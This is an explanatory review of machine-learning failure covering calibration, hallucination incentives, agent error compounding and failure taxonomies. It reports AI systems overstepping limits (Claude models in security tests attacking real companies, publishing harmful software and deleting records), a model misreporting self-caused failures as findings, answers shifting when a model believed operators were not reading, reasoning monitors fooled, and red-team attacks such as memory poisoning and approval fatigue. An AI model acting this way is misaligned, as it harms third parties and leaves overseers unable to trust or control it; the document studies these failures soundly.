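*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) attributes every failure to a lack of reliability or a lack of robustness. The US standards agency NIST defines reliability as the ability to do a job without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness usually means continuing to work when conditions change. Neither is a single quantity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a model that does well on one measure of reliability may do badly on others.

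### How well the schemes work

A useful scheme should have a place for every important failure. Microsoft's list is broad, but it has no entry for overconfidence or for networks that miss important changes, and it predates today's language-model agents. Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that it might be incomplete and planned to update it. Heim and colleagues' two categories leave fewer gaps, but they are so broad that knowing a failure's category reveals little about what happened. The final step of Peychev and colleagues' program usefully shows how many errors the other categories don't explain.

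Categories should also overlap as little as possible. If fog causes a car's camera to miss a sign, the failure could fall under distribution shift, common corruptions or incomplete testing in Microsoft's list. Incomplete testing is a mistake by the developers, and it may accompany any of the others. The list also separates perturbation attacks from adversarial examples in the physical world, although a printed pattern that fools a camera fits both descriptions.

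The four ImageNet categories overlap because they describe different aspects of a mistake. "Fine-grained" describes how similar two classes are, "spurious correlation" describes what misled the network, and "non-prototypical" describes the object. One mistake can fit all three, and Vasudevan and colleagues say that some images could go in more than one category. *ImageNet-X* avoids the problem by letting annotators mark several factors for each image.

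When categories overlap, two people may sort the same error differently. The five ImageNet reviewers settled their differences by discussion, so their final labels do not show how often they would have agreed independently. The best available check is to compare the categories they gave ViT-3B's errors with those the automated program gave.

| Reviewers' category | Errors | Program chose the same category | Program chose another category | Program found no explanation |
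|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
| Out of vocabulary | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| All | 378 | 231 | 85 | 62 |

Peychev and colleagues report 73.1% agreement on the 316 errors that their program explained, and conclude that the program is well aligned with the expert reviewers. That conclusion is too generous, because a program that labeled all of those errors fine-grained would have matched the reviewers 69% of the time. The agreement is only about 0.44 when corrected for chance with the same formula as error consistency. The 12 matches on non-prototypical objects are also guaranteed, because the program takes them from the reviewers' own list.

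The program agrees with the reviewers least on spurious correlations, matching them on only 7 of 52 errors. The reviewers are not always right, and when Peychev and colleagues looked at the 85 conflicting cases, they clearly preferred the reviewers' choice in only 32. Still, the program's counts of fine-grained errors are much more trustworthy than its counts of spurious correlations.

Heim and colleagues' division depends on how clearly a developer has stated the conditions of use. Missing a pedestrian in fog is a lack of reliability if the detector is meant to work in fog, but a lack of robustness if it is meant only for clear weather. Two engineers with the same written conditions should usually agree on how to classify an error, but without them they can only guess.

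Finally, a category is most useful if it suggests what to do. A bad label needs correcting, and a network that often labels objects that are outside its vocabulary needs a way to answer "none of these". Developers can check for a suspected shortcut by testing images without the cue. Siva Kumar and colleagues deliberately prescribe no technical fixes, because defences depend on the situation, but their list led Microsoft to require its engineers to identify the threats to a machine-learning system before they deploy it.

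The distinction between reliability and robustness also affects how developers can respond to a failure. If a detector fails in conditions it was built for, they have to improve it or add a safeguard. If it fails only outside those conditions, they can also restrict where it is used, provided that the system can recognise when it is outside them.

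## Do networks signal when they are likely to be wrong?

Low confidence from the network would be the most obvious warning that a system is operating outside its intended conditions. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If its confidence is low on 45 of those, a radiologist can check them, and five errors reach patients. If its confidence is 99% on all 50, nobody has a reason to check them. The network's error rate is 5% in both cases, but unflagged errors are more dangerous because no person or backup system gets the chance to correct them.

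A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Confidence* typically means the probability of the predicted class, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) explains.

### Meaningless images

Networks can be highly confident even when an image shows nothing recognizable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by randomly altering them and keeping any result that beat the network's best score so far for any class. On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits.

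Networks trained on ImageNet were harder to fool. When the program altered pixels independently, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. When it built images from regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images had a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", without showing the object.

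Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because a classifier divides up the whole space of possible inputs, including regions far from any training example. For example, the linear classifier from the first section gives the point (2, 1) a score of 5, which a two-class softmax can turn into 99.3% confidence. The point (20, 10) scores 95, which makes the confidence indistinguishable from 100%, even if no training example is near it.

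Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class did not help on MNIST, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet it cut median confidence to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the extra class, so it had probably learned the generator's style. Fooling images are unlikely to occur by accident, and these networks are old, but the experiment still shows that high confidence is poor evidence that an input resembles the training data.

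### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, acc_b is their accuracy and conf_b is their average confidence.

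Suppose a network makes ten predictions. Five have 90% confidence, and four of them are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points. The other five have 60% confidence, and two of them are right, a gap of 20 points. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 15 points.

However, a network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Six of the ten predictions are right, so a network that gave each of them 60% confidence would have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about constant confidence in general. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises uninformative confidence. Lower is better, and the original network scores 0.225,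 compared with 0.240 for the constant one.

### Calibration when the data shift

Developers can quite easily calibrate a network on ordinary data, but it may not stay calibrated on other data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared a plain ResNet-50 with three remedies on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one constant, chosen on held-out ordinary images. Dropout averages the predictions from many runs with random parts of the network switched off. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different starting weights.

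| Method | Median ECE under corruption | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Dropout | 4.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Ensemble | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and under mild corruption, but did worse than other methods as corruption increased. On shifted advertising data, it raised the median expected calibration error from the plain network's 9.7 points to 11.3. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. However, a deliberate search can still fool an ensemble. For 231 ImageNet classes, Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images to which three different networks gave an average confidence of at least 90%.

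Those results come from older models, and newer vision models can be better calibrated from the start. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a vision-language model with no extra training on the test classes had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43 percentage points across ten fine-grained classification datasets, at 74.3% accuracy. That average does not cover changes such as fog or a new hospital's scanner, so it is weak evidence about calibration under shift. The eye-disease networks studied by D'Amour and colleagues are a reason for caution, because they performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but differently on images from a new one.

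Language models can also state their confidence in words or as a percentage, but recent results for this are worse. Instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Calibration varies among larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, two beat the human tester, and newer models were not always better.

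Few users ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so it matters whether the model hedges unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Overconfidence in language models looks at least partly fixable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a model's internal activity gives well-calibrated estimates of its accuracy, but that its stated confidence depends on a nearly unrelated direction in that activity. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training turned most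 confident errors into low-confidence ones without reducing reasoning accuracy.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The baseline method flags every input on which the network's confidence falls below a threshold, so it misses foreign inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. When Ovadia and colleagues ran digit classifiers on pictures of letters, most of the methods they tested gave high-confidence answers.

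Feature-distance methods instead record the internal features that the network's later layers compute for the training images, then measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the nearest class. In the linear example, if all the training points lay within 3 units of (2, 1), the point (20, 10) would stand out because it is about 20 units away, even though the classifier has perfect confidence there. But these methods can only detect differences that change the features. A classifier that ignores ten coordinates, like the one Jacobsen and colleagues built for the spheres, computes the same features whatever values those coordinates take.

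OpenOOD, a public benchmark for such detectors, divides its test sets into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near and handwritten digits are far. Near cases are harder because a new class that shares most of its features with a known one looks much like an unusual member of that class, so a detector strict enough to catch it will also raise many false alarms.

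Ovadia and colleagues tested a realistic case in which the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. They trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and from 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which tended to abstain when asked about invented entities but often made things up about obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers (The Decoder, *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*). Their explanation is that a few fragments in the training data are enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one.

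Even a perfect novelty detector can miss errors and flag correct answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images come from the familiar source and 100 from a new one, and the network gets 45 of the familiar images and 30 of the new ones wrong. Flagging every new image catches 30 of the 75 errors, but it also flags 70 correct answers and misses the 45 errors on familiar images. A network may easily recognize a dog in a drawing, even if drawings are new to it, yet confuse two familiar breeds of large white dog. A new image guarantees an error only when the right answer is not among the network's classes.

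### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, the network abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers. The table shows an invented example of 1,000 inputs, 100 of which the network would get wrong if it answered them all.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
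| None | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 92% | 50 | 5.4% | 30 |
| 90% | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 120 |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 306 |

The first step removes 50 errors and withholds 30 correct answers, while the last removes 14 errors and withholds another 186 correct answers, about 13 for each error avoided. This trade-off depends on errors being concentrated at low confidence. A hospital that chose the 90% threshold for its 2.5% error rate could get a very different rate after replacing its scanner.

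The best threshold depends on the costs. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of abstaining.

If an error carries a loss of 100 and sending a scan to a radiologist carries a loss of 1, the system should answer only above 99% confidence. A car can't defer to a human so easily. At 100 km/h it covers about 28 metres a second, so if the driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels nearly 140 metres first. It needs an automatic fallback, such as braking, which can itself cause a collision. If that fallback carries a loss of 20, the car should act on any answer above 80% confidence, and it will make more errors than it would with a 99% threshold. Better perception or a safer fallback would help here, unlike a stricter threshold.

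Language models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, with 20.6% right, but it got 76.8% wrong. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so most of its abstentions had avoided errors.

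### Why language models state falsehoods confidently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds on that kind of ranking to give a general explanation of *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods. The explanation has one part for each of the two stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues prove that even with error-free training data,

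err ≥ 2 × err_valid − v/e − δ.

Here err is the share of generated answers that are false, v is the largest number of valid answers to any question, e is the smallest number of false answers to any question, and δ is a calibration gap that pretraining tends to keep small. The term err_valid is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to classify answers as true or false, in a mix that is half true answers and half random false ones. For a birthday, v is 2 (the date and "I don't know") and e is 364. If the model misclassifies 10% of the mix, at least about 19.5% of its generated answers will be false, minus δ. A related result is easier to apply. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

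Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten more right, and scores 70. Developers who select models by score will choose the second model, even though it gives 30 wrong answers.

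Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so the guesser's score falls to −20 while the other model's stays at 60.

The SimpleQA paper tested the incentive on four leading models from early 2026. In the modified version, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

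| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with abstention | Net score, ordinary | Net score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but accuracy alone would show only a drop of seven percentage points. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four ordinary models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

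The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful remedy, but it does not show that those scores caused the models' guessing. Other causes are plausible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes guessing to benchmark scoring, but adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, which new benchmarks would not change. GPT-5-mini also fits poorly with the strongest form of the claim that scoring causes guessing, since OpenAI released the model even though it abstains on most SimpleQA questions, which lowers its accuracy.

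Kalai and colleagues argue, against some other researchers, that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining, because a later version can decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the paper, adds that higher accuracy alone will not solve the problem, since some questions have no answer that a model could find. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights reached calibration comparable to that of leading models, which supports the view that knowing facts and recognising ignorance are separate abilities.

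The proposed remedy has practical problems. Models may not adjust to a stated confidence target. One earlier attempt to train them to do so did not make them behave differently at different targets, though *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method that does. Users also rarely state a target, as the SimpleQA paper acknowledges, so a model that abstains well in a test may still guess in conversation.

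Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also gives no credit for asking what the user meant. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

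## Which failures do language models and agents add?

Most of the failures found in classifiers also occur in language models. Vision-language models follow misleading cues and miss changes in pictures, models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and many produce confident false statements. Language models also fail in ways that ordinary classifiers don't, because they take instructions in free text and their output is partly random. Many now work as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

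### Wording and format

A language model can give a different answer when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. This failure resembles a small-perturbation failure, but it needs no attacker, since users word the same request in many ways. No norm measures the size of a rewording, so a person has to judge whether two versions mean the same thing.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The investigators stopped a replay of the test at many points and asked the model whether its actions were having real effects. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The model had the same evidence available in both cases.

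The format of a model's output can also cause failures when a program has to read it. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a language model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a model of 14 billion weights, format errors caused 53% of the system's failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. This result was an outlier with a small, older model, but it shows that a low score doesn't always mean poor reasoning. The multimodal model that named classes outside ImageNet's list had a similar problem.

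### Different answers on repeated runs

A typical image classifier always gives the same image the same label. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and usually draws one at random. A different word early on can change the answer.

A single run is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services, describes a stricter measure in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*. Every model attempts each office-software task five times, and a task counts as reliably solved only if all five attempts succeed.

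Suppose two models each succeed in 90% of attempts, and a task counts as reliably solved if a model succeeds on all five of five attempts. The first model always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it reliably solves 90%. The second has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so it reliably solves only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Retrying after a failure usually works for the second model but never for the first.

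### Errors over a long task

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent and any failed step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chance falls below one half after 69 steps. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

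Real steps are not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half, its average is still 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks. Agents can also recover from mistakes. For example, a coding agent can run a test, read the error message and try again. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do damage, the rate of fatal mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes about 90% of the tasks.

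But one mistake can also cause others, because an agent's earlier output becomes part of the input for its later steps. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports an audit of 824 logs from multi-agent systems, in which a single error could spread from message to message until the whole system failed.

Anthropic's replays of the Claude Mythos 5 test show how a model's earlier steps can make it less likely to change course. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came at the end of the input, in 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

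The original run lasted about 1,880 actions. If each action had carried an independent 1% chance of ending the run, the chance of it lasting that long would have been less than one in a hundred million. The model was good at getting around obstacles, such as failed attempts to register an account, but it did not correct the false premise behind the effort.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between runs. They use the decomposition

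error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely random.

We can write an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and measure distances by summing squared differences. The table applies this to three invented models that each answer the same question ten times. The correct option is A.

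| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A six times, B twice, C twice | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the probabilities that models assign to the options, but a version based on squared differences gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those tests partly reflects sensitivity to the input.

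Errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone might explain this, since hard questions take longer, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were considerably more random in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were more random or about as random as those of smaller models. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger networks had mostly learned to head for the lowest point, but still could not follow a long path steadily.

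Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they point out that random errors usually accumulate unless something corrects them. Suppose each step pushes a result off course by an independent random amount with standard deviation 1. After 100 steps, the total deviation has a standard deviation of 10. If the agent removes half of the total deviation before each step, the standard deviation levels off at about 1.15.

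Averaging several answers is one form of correction. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. For the second model in the table, averaging seven answers would cut the variance from 0.56 to 0.08 but leave the squared bias at 0.24. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

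The paper predicts that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited. As the table shows, error-incoherence can rise simply because a model has begun to get a question right some of the time, which may explain part of the trend on hard questions. The tasks also had clear targets, which the researchers believe matched the goals the models had learned. The researchers expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

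### Two ways to sort agent failures

In 2025 Microsoft extended its 2019 list of machine-learning failures to agents. The new list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, is based on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company started with failures found by its red team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses. Other Microsoft teams and outside developers then helped refine the list.

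The taxonomy sorts failures by what they harm and by whether they are new. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example by letting an attacker change the agent's goal. Safety failures harm users or society, for example by giving some people worse service than others. Each failure is also either novel, such as a breakdown in communication between agents, or already known from other AI systems, such as bias or confident falsehoods. Some known failures become more serious in an agent. For example, if an attacker gets a false instruction into an agent's long-term memory, the agent may act on it in later sessions.

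The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy relied heavily on expected failures. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of attacks on working agents. One covers material that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps, even though no single step looks suspicious. The weakness that the red team exploited most consistently was already in the taxonomy. An attacker can get past the human who is supposed to approve an agent's actions, because people who receive many approval requests tire of reading them and because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result.

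Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from records of failures instead. They studied seven systems in which several language-model agents work together and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories. The shares come from 1,642 recorded runs.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task's requirements, repeats a finished step or does not know when to stop |
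| **Misalignment between agents** | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's message or acts against its own reasoning |
| **Verification** | 23.5% | The agents stop too early, skip the final check or check the result wrongly |

Human raters agreed with each other at 0.88, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model applying the same categories agreed with people at 0.77. Both scores are well above the 0.44 agreement between the ImageNet reviewers and the program that automated their work. The share of failures in each category is less certain than the categories themselves, because the shares changed with the sample and the systems used GPT-4-era models.

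High agreement means that people can apply the categories consistently, but the list may still leave out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and sorted them into 65 types. It then mapped these types to Cemri and colleagues' 14 modes, and 63% of the reported failures belonged to types with no counterpart. That figure is rough, because when the researchers judged 50 failures one by one, they agreed with the mapping on 36, an agreement of only about 0.32 after correction for chance.

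Some of the gaps come from differences between systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of their failures cannot occur in a team with one employer and a shared workspace, but they cannot lose a shared conversation history because they do not have one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts the scheme to a single agent operating a computer through its screen. It removes failures that require a second agent and adds cases where the agent fails to connect an instruction with the right item on the screen. Developers should therefore treat either taxonomy as a starting list and adapt it to their system.

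### Similar scores, different failures

A taxonomy helps compare models because benchmark totals can hide how each model fails. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

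Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Different models can make very different mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. The false finding is harder to notice than the crowded chart because someone has to examine the experiment to discover it. These are single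 examples from different tasks, so they don't show that either model is immune to the other's mistake.

Hong (2026) found a clearer gap a month later when testing newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check itself may not catch these faults. The test covers few tasks from one organisation, and the gap could differ elsewhere.

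### When a model treats the real world as a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's database.
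- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records there.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into unrelated systems nearby. It stopped attacking one of them when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the events as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too generous because the explanation had relied on the models' own written reasoning.

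There was some distribution shift, because Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted systems. But unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because Claude Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems that it misread during the task. When the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the test on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the test, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

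The investigators then strengthened the signs of a real network at one point in the replay. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the harmful course about 45% of the time, as often as before. This is an invariance failure because the right action had become clearer but the model's behavior did not change. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the live internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route.

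The other two models Anthropic studied closely failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that it had no authorisation. The research model's behaviour depended more on its stated belief about whether the company was real. It backed off in every replay when the investigators inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real, and in none when the sentence described a simulation. Without an inserted sentence, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

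Anthropic calls the two underlying faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or worked with other agents. The models therefore had a "wrong aim" only in the limited sense that they pursued the intended goal without giving enough weight to the harm they might do on the way. An unfamiliar situation and this lack of restraint together best explain what Mythos 5 did. For Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real, its failure to check whether it was authorized explains more.

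These errors were more consistent than *The Hot Mess of AI* would suggest for such long tasks. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic selected the original incidents because they were harmful, so those incidents cannot show how often long tasks produce consistent errors.

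Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the records of the three main incidents. The monitors flagged two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly said the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as having no real consequences. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

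## How can unknown failures be found before deployment?

Anthropic's models had already broken into real systems by the time the company found out. Developers would rather find such failures during testing, but they can't list every situation a model will be used in. Testing on random inputs doesn't require a list, but it finds rare failures slowly.

### What random testing can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each input, and a tester tries n independent inputs. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

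(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the bound is 0.1%. The model may be much better than that, but the tests cannot rule out one failure per thousand inputs, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. For the same reason, test drives alone can hardly show that a car is safe.

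The rule assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as inputs in deployment, and that the tester recognises every failure. If the 3,000 inputs are video frames from 30 drives, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 10%. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over all inputs. If 30 of the 3,000 images show pedestrians in dark clothing at night, the bound for those pedestrians is about 10%, so a perfect result guarantees little about worst-group accuracy. If no image shows snow, the test gives no bound for snow.

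### Grouping the errors

If a model already makes some mistakes on labelled data, developers can look for what those mistakes have in common. *Domino*, a method by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), automates this:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it has not seen, and record its predictions.
2. Use CLIP to turn each image into a vector, so that similar images get similar vectors.
3. Group images that have similar vectors, labels and predictions. One group might contain cars that the model calls trucks.
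4. Compare each group with the vectors of many phrases, and use the closest phrase, such as "a car in the snow", as its description.

In tests on 1,235 cases with a known weak subgroup, Domino found the subgroup in 36%. A later method, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), trains a linear classifier for each class to separate the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Each classifier gives a direction in latent space along which errors become more common, and this direction often corresponds to something people can describe.

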